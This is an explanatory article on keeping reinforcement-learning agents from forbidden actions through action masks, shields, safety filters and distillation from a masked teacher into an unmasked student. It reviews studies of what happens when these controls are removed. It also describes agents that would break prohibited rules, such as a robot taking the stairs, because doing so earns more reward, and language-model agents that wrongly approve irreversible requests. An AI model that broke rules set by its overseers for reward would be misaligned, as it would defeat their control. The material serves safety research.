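# Training agents to avoid forbidden actions by distillation from a rule-constrained teacher

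## Masks, teachers and students

Distillation from a rule-constrained teacher trains an AI agent to avoid actions that a rule forbids. The teacher is an agent acting under a mechanism that removes the forbidden actions from its options. The student is another agent that learns to reproduce the teacher's choices and then acts without the mechanism. Researchers have used versions of the method on small game-playing agents, robots, and language models that call software tools. The alternative is to keep the mechanism in place permanently, which is simpler and, as long as the mechanism works, safer.

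A delivery robot in an office building illustrates the basic terms. At each step it chooses one of four actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right or wait. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. After each action the robot is in a new situation and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. This robot earns reward for delivering a parcel and loses a little for every second that passes. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a single delivery.

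The building's manager adds a rule that the robot must not drive forward when it is within a metre of the top of a staircase and facing the stairs. Driving forward is then a *forbidden action*, meaning one that a stated rule excludes in the current situation, whether or not it would earn reward. The same action is allowed in the corridor.

### How a mask works

Most policy networks do not output probabilities directly. They output a score for each action, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

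$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the score of action $a_i$ in situation $s$. An *action mask* sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest before the agent chooses. In code, the mask usually replaces the forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. With the same scores at the staircase, masking lowers the probability of driving forward to 0 and raises the other three to 0.33 each.

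Suppose instead that the robot's network gives driving forward a score of 2 and every other action a score of 1. Without the mask, the robot would drive forward with probability 0.48 and take each other action with probability 0.17. With the mask, the probabilities are again 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The masked robot behaves just as it did with equal scores, even though its network now favours driving off the landing. The *forbidden mass* is the total probability that a policy gives to forbidden actions in one situation. Here it is 0.48 before masking and zero after it.

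The mask also changes what the network learns. Policy-gradient training, the common family of methods that Huang and Ontañón study, raises the score of an action that led to reward and lowers the others. In their example, the agent picks the first of four actions and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the four scores move in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, they move in proportion to 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The zero means this step gives the network no signal about the forbidden action's score.

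### Shields and safety filters

A mask that blocks only the actions the rule explicitly forbids can act too late to prevent a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The delivery robot has the same problem on a polished floor. When it is two metres from the stairs at full speed, the one-metre rule still allows it to drive forward, but one more forward action may leave it unable to stop in time.

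A *shield* is a mask computed by looking ahead, so that it also blocks permitted actions that lead to unavoidable violations. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest chance of a violation in the remaining $h-1$ steps that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the actions whose risk stays at or below a threshold and passes the agent a yes-or-no mask. Their sample code looks 15 steps ahead with a threshold of 0.05, so an action with a one-in-twenty chance of ending badly would still pass. If no action meets the threshold, the shield offers the least risky ones. A shielded agent is therefore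 only as safe as its threshold and its model of the environment.

Masks and shields need a list of actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a *safety filter* instead replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one close to it. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action projection and writes it as a small optimisation problem, which finds the action closest to the agent's own that passes a safety check. If the robot steers straight at the stairs, the filter turns the wheels just far enough to miss them. Control engineers also use "safety filter" more broadly. The *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes it as a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching scheme, which together override the task controller only when its action would endanger safety.

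### From teacher to student

The *teacher* is the policy to be copied, here one that a mask, a shield or a filter keeps from forbidden actions. The *student* is the policy that learns to copy it and then acts without the mask. *Distillation* is the training that teaches the student to do this. For the delivery robot, the masked teacher could drive around a simulated building while the engineers record the sensor readings at each step and the teacher's action, or preferably all four of its action probabilities. They then adjust the student's network until it gives similar outputs for the same readings, using a loss function to measure the similarity. At the top of the stairs, the student's target probability for driving forward is zero.

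A softmax over finite scores never yields an exact zero, so a student that samples its actions always has some chance of taking a forbidden one. Even a small chance adds up over many decisions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, calculate that an agent with a 5% chance of wrongly granting a request is more likely than not to have granted one after 14 independent requests. A *violation rate* therefore needs a unit, either the share of decisions or the share of episodes in which the agent takes a forbidden action. A student that always takes its most probable action avoids the risk from sampling, but it still drives forward whenever it mistakes the landing for an ordinary corridor.

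### Four ways to impose the rule

The distilled student competes with three older arrangements.

The oldest approach is a *penalty*. The robot can drive at the stairs, but it loses reward each time it does. Krasowski and colleagues class penalties as soft constraints. The agent can try anything during training and usually becomes safer with experience, but its safety is never guaranteed. The advantage of penalties is that they need no explicit model of the environment. *VAM* (2026), a study of masks for language models playing chess, relates the penalty to the mask mathematically. A finite penalty discourages an action, while in the limit of an infinite penalty the best policy gives the action zero probability, as a mask would.

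Finite penalties are hard to set. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. On the smallest map, 4 by 4, agents with a penalty of 0.01 reached the target score of 40, but agents with a penalty of 1 scored zero because the penalty discouraged them from exploring. On the larger maps, agents trained with any of these penalties scored no higher than 1. Agents with a mask reached 40 on every map.

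With a *permanent mask*, the agent trains and operates under the same mask. If the mask is correct, the probability of a forbidden action is zero at every step, whatever the underlying network's output. Krasowski and colleagues found similar results outside discrete masking, where masking, projection and replacement of unsafe actions all kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe action, so errors in the mask can reduce performance as well as safety.

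A *removed mask* is used during training to speed up learning, then taken away. This is the easiest way to get an agent that needs no mask, but it often works poorly because masked training teaches the network little about which actions are forbidden.

The *distilled student* also works without a mask, but it is explicitly trained to match the teacher's zero probability for forbidden actions. This requires a second round of training. Few studies compare such a student directly with a permanent mask, so much of the evidence for or against it has to come from similar set-ups.

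Older work on rules for software agents made a similar distinction between preventing violations and punishing them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) separates *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, from *enforcement*, which detects them and reacts. Masks are a form of regimentation, and penalties are a form of enforcement. A distilled student fits neither category, because nothing blocks its forbidden actions and it need not be penalized afterwards.

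### Why an agent may have to act without a mask

Masking requires knowing at every step which actions the rule excludes, and that information may be missing when the agent is in use. If a correct mask is permanently available, there seems to be little reason to give it up.

Sometimes the rule depends on facts that only a simulator can supply. For example, the simulator has the exact distance to the stairs, while the real robot has only an imperfect camera view. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls such facts *privileged information*, gives contact forces and terrain geometry as examples, and recommends training a teacher on them and a student on data from the robot's own sensors. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, dates the idea of learning from a teacher with privileged information to 2009. The approach is now common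 in robotics. In *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026), teachers correct a humanoid robot's movement commands using obstacle shapes known only in simulation, and the students are the policies meant for deployment. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a student on camera images, the robot's speed and the action the robot was about to take. That student is itself a safety filter that corrects another policy's actions, so it is related to the distilled student described above but is not an example of one.

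In other cases the facts are available, but the computation is too demanding. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the effort of working out a shield in advance grows exponentially with the dimensions of the situations and actions, which limits this approach to small environments. Its method instead computes the safety of the next actions while the agent is on its way to the next decision, which adds work during operation. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in complex, time-critical settings even building the set of safe actions on the spot can take too long. Writing the model down also takes labour. Pranger and Könighofer built their software to spare users most of the technical work, but users must still describe the environment in a formal language that many practitioners have never learned.

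Tian and colleagues study small language models that run on a user's own device, handle private files and payments, and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. For an irreversible step such as deleting a file, the small model is the last check. Judging each request afresh in a clean context reduces its errors, but adds a model call every time the agent is about to carry out a request, on a device that must respond quickly. The researchers instead distilled better decisions into the small model, which then needs no extra calls or instructions. Their teacher was an unmasked model that was less prone to the error.

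Finally, the rule may be impossible to write as code. "Do not put anything where a child could knock it over" is harder to program than "not within a metre of the stairs" because it depends on what counts as a child's reach and on what is standing on the table. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots, passes a policy of 13 rules to a set of gates that review each candidate action. Each gate also receives the user's instruction, current camera images, the robot's state and its last five actions. Such a check can run during operation, but its judgement can be wrong, so even when a mask sets an action's probability to exactly zero, there is no guarantee that it was the right action to forbid.

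### Impossible actions and prohibited ones

Much of the research on masks concerns *impossible* actions, which the agent can select but the environment will not carry out. Huang and Ontañón give the example of walking into a wall, where the game discards the attempt. The safety question concerns *prohibited* actions, which the environment will carry out but a rule forbids. The delivery robot can attempt both kinds, wasting a second if it drives at a wall but going down the stairs if it drives at them.

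Researchers often use "invalid" for both inapplicable and unsafe actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, define a valid action as one that is applicable, meaning that its preconditions hold, and also safe. Their experiments, however, focus on actions that test applicability, such as opening a door, which works only next to a closed door. The environment may ignore, penalise or block an invalid action, and their analysis assumes that such an action is always worse for the agent than some valid alternative.

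That assumption is reasonable for impossible actions but can fail for prohibited ones. Suppose the robot is sturdy enough to bump down the stairs and deliver its parcel a minute early, and the manager forbids this because someone might be coming up. An agent that learns from reward alone will eventually stop driving at walls, because doing so gains it nothing, but it has an incentive to take the stairs, because the early delivery earns more reward. Findings about how well unmasked agents avoid impossible actions are therefore weak evidence about how well they avoid prohibited ones, even though the mask is calculated the same way for both.

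Masks can easily be extended to prohibited actions. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, masking had previously been used only to exclude invalid actions. They used it to exclude possible but unwise ones, such as ordering more than twice the previous period's demand. This use was not entirely new, since shielding had blocked possible but dangerous actions since at least 2017, but most masking experiments do come from work on invalid actions.

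Impossible and forbidden actions also differ in the consequences of a single mistake. An agent that tries an impossible action can usually try again at the next step. One decision that Tian and colleagues' on-device agents make is whether to delete files under a legal hold, which is an order to preserve them. If an agent deletes such a file, the deletion succeeds like any other and the rule is broken.

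## What happens when a training mask is removed

Ordinary policy-gradient training gives a network no way to learn a rule while a mask is enforcing it, so the network can't be relied on to follow the rule once the mask is removed.

### The zero gradient

A policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to a derivative, multiplied by a measure of how well the chosen action turned out. If the agent chose action $a_k$ in situation $s$ without a mask, the derivative for the score $l_i$ is

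$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_k \mid s)}{\partial l_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=k] - \pi(a_i \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. With a mask, the same formula holds for the permitted actions, using the masked probabilities $\pi'$. For a forbidden action, however, the mask has overwritten the score with a constant. Changing $l_i$ then has no effect on the output, so

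$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a_k \mid s)}{\partial l_i} = 0 \quad \text{if } a_i \text{ is forbidden in } s.$$

This happens even though the training works correctly. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Training improves the network and the mask as a single system, in which the score of a forbidden action is irrelevant. More training therefore does not help, and a penalty for violations does not help either, because the agent never commits one while the mask is on.

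The forbidden action's score still changes, because the network uses the same weights in every situation. Suppose the delivery robot's score for driving forward is a weight $w$ times a single sensor feature, "clear floor ahead", which equals 1 in the corridor and 0.9 at the top of the stairs. The other three scores stay at 0. Training raises $w$ from 0 to 3, because driving forward in the corridor earns reward. At the stairs the score is now 2.7, so without the mask the robot would drive forward with probability $e^{2.7}/(e^{2.7}+3) = 0.83$. The forbidden mass there has more than tripled from its initial 0.25, although the robot never drove forward there during training.

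A real network has many more features and could learn to tell a landing from a corridor, perhaps for some other purpose, such as deciding when to turn. But masked training never rewards it for using that difference to lower the score of driving forward.

### A harvesting game without its mask

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón directly tested removing the mask in their harvesting game. The agent gives orders to units and earns one point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. Each order has eight parts, the first of which is the map cell of the unit that should act. Usually only two cells hold a unit the agent can command, whatever the size of the map, so a random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on the 4-by-4 map and about 0.3% of the time on the 24-by-24 map.

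Agents that kept the mask scored 40 on every map. Agents trained the same way, but with the mask removed after training, scored 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 and 17.3 on the two middle ones, and 17.4 on the largest, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds. On the smallest map, they picked an invalid cell about 64 times per game and a unit that belonged to someone else another 18 times. On the largest map, they picked an invalid cell about 150 times per game, which is three-quarters of the maximum game length.

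Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask still do something useful without it, and do much better than agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions. The second claim holds on the three larger maps but not on the smallest, where agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 also reached 40 points and averaged only 0.02 invalid actions per game, compared with 64 for the agents that had lost their mask.

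For a safety rule, the number of invalid picks matters more than the score. An invalid pick only wastes a step, so a policy that makes them most of the time can still score 17 points. If each invalid pick meant driving down the stairs, the agent would break the rule within the first few steps of nearly every game.

The experiment also removed only a partial mask, which covered two of the eight parts of an order: the unit that acts and the unit it attacks. Even with the mask on, an agent could tell a worker to harvest in a direction where there was nothing to harvest, and it had to learn from reward not to. Removing a complete mask might do more damage, because the network would have learned about even fewer of the invalid actions, but the results don't show whether it would.

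The same study includes a variant that gives forbidden actions a gradient. The agent chooses from the masked probabilities, but the update uses the unmasked ones. A forbidden action's score then falls whenever a permitted action turns out well and rises whenever one turns out badly, so the update does not reliably teach the agent the rule. These agents scored 38.5 or more on every map, but their policies changed abruptly from one update to the next. On the largest map they needed 49% of the training steps to reach the target score, compared with 18% for agents with an ordinary mask. Huang and Ontañón did not test them with the mask off. Distillation gives forbidden actions a gradient more directly, by setting the student a target probability of zero for them.

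### The cost of training with no mask at all

If a masked agent learns nothing about forbidden actions, it could instead try them in a simulator and learn from the results, but this often goes badly even when the actions are merely useless. Zabounidis and colleagues explain why and call the problem *valid action suppression*.

Their example is an agent that must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", an action that does nothing anywhere else. Early in training the agent tries descending in the corridor and gains nothing, so each update lowers that action's score. The corridor and the staircase share weights, so the score also falls at the staircase before the agent ever reaches it. The delivery robot had the reverse problem, because success in the corridor raised the score of an action that was forbidden at the stairs.

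The proof assumes that the score of action $a$ is a weighted sum of features, $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the network's list of features for situation $s$ and $w_a$ holds the weights for that action. It has two conditions:

- In every situation visited so far, the action is invalid and worse than some valid alternative.
- The features of the unvisited situation $s^*$, where the action is valid, overlap with those of the visited situations.

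Each update then lowers the action's score at $s^*$ by

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|A(s,a)|$ is how much worse the action is than the policy's average choice, and the expectation runs over visited situations. The changes to all the scores at $s^*$ add up to zero, so as this score falls, others rise to compensate. It follows that after $T$ updates

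$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ is the sum of the reductions and $n$ is the number of actions. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023. Once the reductions add up to 5.5, it is below 0.0001, and an agent that finally reaches the staircase will almost never try going down.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability under such a bonus, $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future reward. Their strongest agents used $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$. Even if the largest reward were only 1, the bound would be $e^{-500{,}000}$, which is practically zero. An entropy bonus may work better in practice than this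 bound guarantees.

The main experiments use Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid in a given situation. Early in training, fewer than 15% of the actions chosen by unmasked agents were valid. Descending requires standing on a ladder after killing at least eight monsters on the current floor. Where descending was valid, unmasked agents' probability of choosing it fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. Masked agents kept that probability at roughly 0.5 or higher.

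The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps, those with the strongest network design, a hybrid of two kinds of memory network, reached an average return of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked agents. With two simpler designs, unmasked agents reached 36.7 against 38.3 and 26.9 against 30.4. In Craftax, then, suppression mostly slows training, so unmasked training in a simulator seems a reasonable way to get an agent that needs no mask.

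The Craftax agents learned to avoid invalid actions only because those actions were useless. When breaking a rule brings more reward, as it does for the delivery robot that saves a minute by taking the stairs, training without the mask would raise the forbidden action's score.

### What the network represents behind a mask

Zabounidis and colleagues also correlated the activity of the network's last layer before the scores in situations where an action was valid with its activity where the same action was invalid. A correlation near 1 means that the network represents both situations almost identically. The correlation stayed at roughly 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training in masked agents, but fell to about 0.3 for the action of descending in unmasked agents.

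The scores show the same pattern. During the first 200 million frames, a masked agent's network gave descending a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 when that action was invalid. This directly measures forbidden mass from just one of the 35 or more actions that are invalid at any moment. While the mask is on, this mass doesn't affect what the agent does.

### Replacing the true mask with a learned one

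Their solution is a *learned mask*, a classifier that predicts which actions are permitted and stands in for the true mask when the agent is in use. They add one small output per action to the policy network, which estimates the probability that the action is valid. During training the true mask still controls what the agent does, and it also supplies the correct answers for the classifier. The total loss is

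$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

with $\lambda = 10$ in the main experiments. The classifier shares most of its layers with the policy, so learning to predict validity also changes the features that the policy uses. The correlation between valid and invalid situations fell to about 0.4. In use, the learned mask blocks every action with a predicted probability of 0.5 or less.

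Most actions are invalid most of the time, so a classifier can get a high accuracy by learning the easy cases. A standard correction called focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. Zabounidis and colleagues add a second weighting, based on how much a mistake would change the agent's behaviour. They take the idea from the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order in which the two are taken. For each action they compute

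$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi^{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{learned}}(a \mid s)\big|$$

where $\pi^{\text{true}}$ and $\pi^{\text{learned}}$ are the policies under the true and the learned mask. They then divide by the sum over all actions. To keep the logarithms finite, they mask with a score of −20 here instead of an effectively infinite one.

For example, suppose the robot is in an ordinary corridor, where driving forward has a score of 2 and each other action has a score of 1. If the classifier wrongly forbids driving forward, that action receives more than 95% of the weight, because the robot would otherwise have chosen it nearly half the time. A wrongly forbidden action that the robot hardly ever takes would receive little weight.

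This weighting is sensible for performance but less so for safety, because it depends on how likely the policy is to take an action, not on how much harm the action would do. If the network assigns a 1% probability to driving at the stairs, wrongly permitting that action adds little to the loss, even though doing it once could destroy the robot. A classifier for a safety rule would need an extra weight for dangerous errors.

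The table gives average returns in Craftax for three network designs, "hybrid", "recurrent" and "plain". The plain design has no memory. In each pair, the first figure is the return under the true mask and the second comes from the column Zabounidis and colleagues label "Pred", for predicted masks.

| Training | Hybrid | Recurrent | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 / 43.9 | 36.7 / 36.7 | 26.9 / 26.9 |
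| Mask only | 45.6 / −0.9 | 38.3 / −0.9 | 30.4 / −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 / 21.2 | 39.2 / 27.5 | 24.6 / 13.7 |
| Mask and classifier, KL-balanced loss | 48.8 / 43.2 | 38.1 / 36.4 | 28.7 / 28.6 |

The figure for agents trained with a mask and no classifier fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing the mask, but it is unclear what replaced the mask in this test. Without a trained classifier, these agents had no meaningful predicted mask to apply. They may have run with no mask at all, or with the output of an untrained classifier, which would block actions more or less arbitrarily. In the appendix, Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing classifier, which is consistent with either possibility. The two figures for agents trained without a mask are identical, which suggests that those agents ran unmasked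 both times.

The difference matters because an arbitrary mask could ruin a good policy. The score of −0.9 is somewhat suspicious. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent would score −0.9 by losing nine points of health without achieving anything. All three designs got exactly this score, with almost no variation between runs. Huang and Ontañón's agents, by contrast, kept between 43% and 84% of their score without a mask, though theirs was a partial mask in a much simpler game. The −0.9 is therefore weak evidence about how badly an agent does when its mask is simply switched off. The measured probabilities of 0.3 to 0.5 for invalid descents are better evidence that the network depends on its mask, because they do not involve the "Pred" test.

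Replacing the true mask with a learned one lowers the agent's score from 48.8 to 43.2, a loss of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues give a headline figure of 2%, but they compare 43.2 with 43.9, which is the score of the agent trained with no mask. Replacing the true mask lowers the score by about 4% for the recurrent design and less than 1% for the plain one. In a separate series of runs with the hybrid design that varied $\lambda$, the loss stayed within 5% when $\lambda$ was 5 or more.

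The comparison with the unmasked agent shows how much masked training helps if the true mask will be missing later. In Craftax, it barely improved final return. In an appendix experiment, a classifier trained alongside an unmasked agent predicted action validity as well as one trained alongside a masked agent. With learned masks, the two agents eventually performed about equally well, though the masked agent learned faster early on and avoided the long period of suppression.

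Both classifiers reached 99% accuracy, but calling every action invalid would already be right 81% to 88% of the time. With 43 predictions per situation, a 1% error rate would mean at least one mistake in about a third of situations, if the errors were independent. Most such mistakes are harmless in Craftax, because its mask forbids many more useless moves than dangerous ones, such as walking into lava. The average return does not distinguish between the two kinds of move, so an agent could score 43.2 and still walk into lava more often than a safety rule would allow.

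An agent with a learned mask still acts behind a mask, though a fallible one, so it is not a distilled student. The advantage of a learned mask is that engineers can inspect the classifier's predictions and correct them individually. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a separate policy output through behavioural cloning (imitating recorded choices), with predicted masks in place throughout. That would be closer to distillation, but they have not tested it.

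### Switching off a shield

The zero gradient is specific to policy-gradient methods, but agents trained with other methods can also fail to learn about blocked actions. In 2022, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reported experiments with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent updates its estimate for the action it took, so if a shield always blocks an action, the network's estimate for it is never corrected by experience. That estimate may well be higher than those for safe actions that the agent has tried and found mediocre.

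The test was a two-player version of Snake, where the rule is to avoid collisions. The researchers trained some agents without a shield and some with one. A third group had an "informed shield", which deducts 100 points for every action it blocks, so the agent gets a negative signal without taking the action. In one series, the rewards encouraged risky play, since agents could win by cutting off the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870, and the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698. Two agents trained with informed shields, one strict and one permissive, won 776 and 741.

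Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because an agent can also lose when the other snake eats its apples first. The researchers also counted collisions by running the agents without a shield at regular intervals during training, and again the agents that had trained unshielded learned best to avoid them. When all four agents played with a shield, the differences nearly disappeared. Each won between 906 and 925 games and lost none to collisions. The researchers concluded that an agent trained with a shield should keep it in use.

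Surprisingly, penalties for blocked actions did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that the penalty arrives too early. A shield blocks an action because it could lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent is penalized before anything has visibly gone wrong and may struggle to learn the connection. Another likely reason is that a shielded agent rarely gets into serious trouble, so it has little practice at getting out. The unshielded agent learned from thousands of simulated crashes, each of which lost it points. Learning this way is acceptable in Snake, but it would not be for a robot on a real staircase, and it would not teach an agent to avoid crashes if crashing earned points.

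Removing the mask gradually seems to work better. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid-world tasks in which the agent cannot see the whole situation. In one, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, and in another, the agent must get past patrolling robots. They considered shields that are too cautious, where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing such a shield can improve performance and makes the network easier to verify formally.

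They compared two ways of switching the shield off after an initial period of training. In a sudden switch-off, the shield disappears all at once and the agent carries on learning without it. In a smooth one, the shield applies at each step with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0. The agent then sometimes takes an action that the shield would have blocked, and receives the negative reward that the shield had been hiding. Over 5,000 training episodes, averaged across the six tasks, the violations were as follows:

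| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Smooth switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The original caption labels these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals. The difference between 502 and 5 is very large. The 27 violations during learning call for some caution, because a slowly fading shield still blocks most forbidden actions for much of the training. The count after learning is more relevant for an agent that will act alone, but it is still not zero.

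In the grid-world tasks, agents that abruptly lost their shield ended up with half as many violations as agents that never had one, which seems to contradict the Snake experiment. The results probably differ because Carr and colleagues kept training their agents after switching the shield off, while the Snake agents went straight from shielded training to unshielded play. The grid-world tasks also have sparse rewards, and agents without a shield often failed to learn them. In both studies, agents learned to avoid violations because violations reduced their reward. Gradual removal reduces the number of violations needed for this learning, but agents must still be able to commit violations during training and lose reward for them.

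### Dependence on a safety filter

When actions are continuous, the agent can receive a misleading training signal rather than none. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes how to train a drone's controller with a safety filter in place. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they have to record the action the agent proposed, along with the result of the filter's corrected action. If the delivery robot steers straight at the stairs and the filter turns it aside, the algorithm records that steering at the stairs led safely past them. The researchers warn that an agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

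Their proposed remedy is to deduct a penalty from the reward according to the size of the correction:

$$R^{\alpha} = R - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{corrected}} \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the action and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the difference is squared, a 20-degree steering correction incurs four times the penalty of a 10-degree one. In principle, the best policy under this reward never proposes an action that needs correcting, so it could run without the filter. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that the result in practice depends on $\alpha$, and that nothing guarantees the trained policy will always propose safe actions.

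The penalty resembles the one for blocked actions in Snake, which helped but still left the best such agent 94 wins behind the agent trained without a shield. A graded penalty gives the agent more information than a fixed one, so it may work better. The drone study does not show whether it is enough once the filter is removed, because the study's aim is good performance with the filter on. The study also describes replacing the proposed action with the corrected one in the training record, so that the agent learns from the filter as it would from an expert. This option is for off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from actions that another policy chose.

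## Building a teacher that cannot break the rule

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a teacher keeps its mask. To build such a teacher, engineers write the rule as a test for permitted actions, make sure at least one action is always permitted, choose a way to exclude the forbidden ones, and train the teacher with those actions excluded.

### Writing the rule as a test

The test takes a situation and an action and returns yes or no. The delivery robot's staircase rule has this form. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) write such tests as preconditions in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each action has a logical formula over true-or-false facts, and the agent may take the action only when the formula holds. For example, in a 2-by-2 Sudoku, the agent may write a 1 in the top left cell only if neither the cell to its right nor the cell below it contains a 1.

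If $C_a(s)$ is 1 when the formula for action $a$ holds in situation $s$ and 0 when it does not, the masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, C_a(s)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, C_b(s)}$$

The test can use only facts included in the description of the situation. A rule such as "do not pay an invoice before a manager has approved it" depends on an earlier event, so the description has to include a record of approvals.

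A teacher that works in a simulator can usually read the facts directly. Han and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the agent receives only images or lists of numbers and a network has to infer the facts. They trained that network alongside the policy, using labels that recorded only whether a step had broken a constraint. Across 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 15% to 100% for a standard agent without a mask. The improvement is large, but some of those agents still broke the rule in one episode out of 20. If the simulator has the exact facts, the test should use them. (A language model that follows a rule written in its prompt is a weaker teacher still, because nothing removes the forbidden action from its options.)

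### Dead ends

The formula above divides by zero in any state where every action is forbidden. A small grid shows how a robot can reach such a state without breaking the rule.

| Start | Ramp | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | Corridor B | Goal |

The robot can move one cell north, south, east or west, or wait. The rule forbids any action that takes the robot onto the stairs. The ramp is steep and polished, so a robot standing on it rolls onto the stairs at the next time step, whatever it does.

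A one-step mask checks only the next cell. At the start, the mask permits moving east because that leads to the ramp, not the stairs. On the ramp, all five actions lead to the stairs, so the mask forbids them all. Common mask code then fails without warning. It replaces all five scores with the same large negative number, the softmax gives each action a probability of 0.2, and the robot picks a forbidden action at random.

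A shield avoids this by calculating the risk of each action with the formula given earlier. The result depends on how many steps the shield looks ahead:

| Action at the start | Next cell | Risk, 1 step ahead | Risk, 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Ramp | 0 | 1 |
| South | Corridor A | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | Start | 0 | 0 |

With one step of look-ahead, the shield is the same as the one-step mask. With two, it blocks the move onto the ramp, and the robot takes the corridor. If the ramp were three cells long, the shield would need four steps of look-ahead, so a shield with a fixed look-ahead can still let the robot enter a long enough dead end. In their experiments, Pranger and Könighofer therefore calculated the risk of a violation at any later time.

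### Choosing the risk threshold

Now suppose the ramp is rougher, so the robot slides onto the stairs with a probability of only 0.005 per step. If it doesn't slide, it can drive south into the corridor. Moving east from the start then has a risk of 0.005. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits the move, and one with a threshold of 0.001 blocks it.

Pranger and Könighofer compared these two thresholds in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. Their agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways. The threshold determined how far from the lava the shield kept the agent. Averaged over five runs, both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

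The few violations under the shield are expected because the threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole episode. The calculation also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a real agent may take another slightly risky action at the next step. A robot that crosses the rough ramp 100 times has a 39% chance of sliding onto the stairs at least once, even though the risk of each crossing is below the 0.01 threshold.

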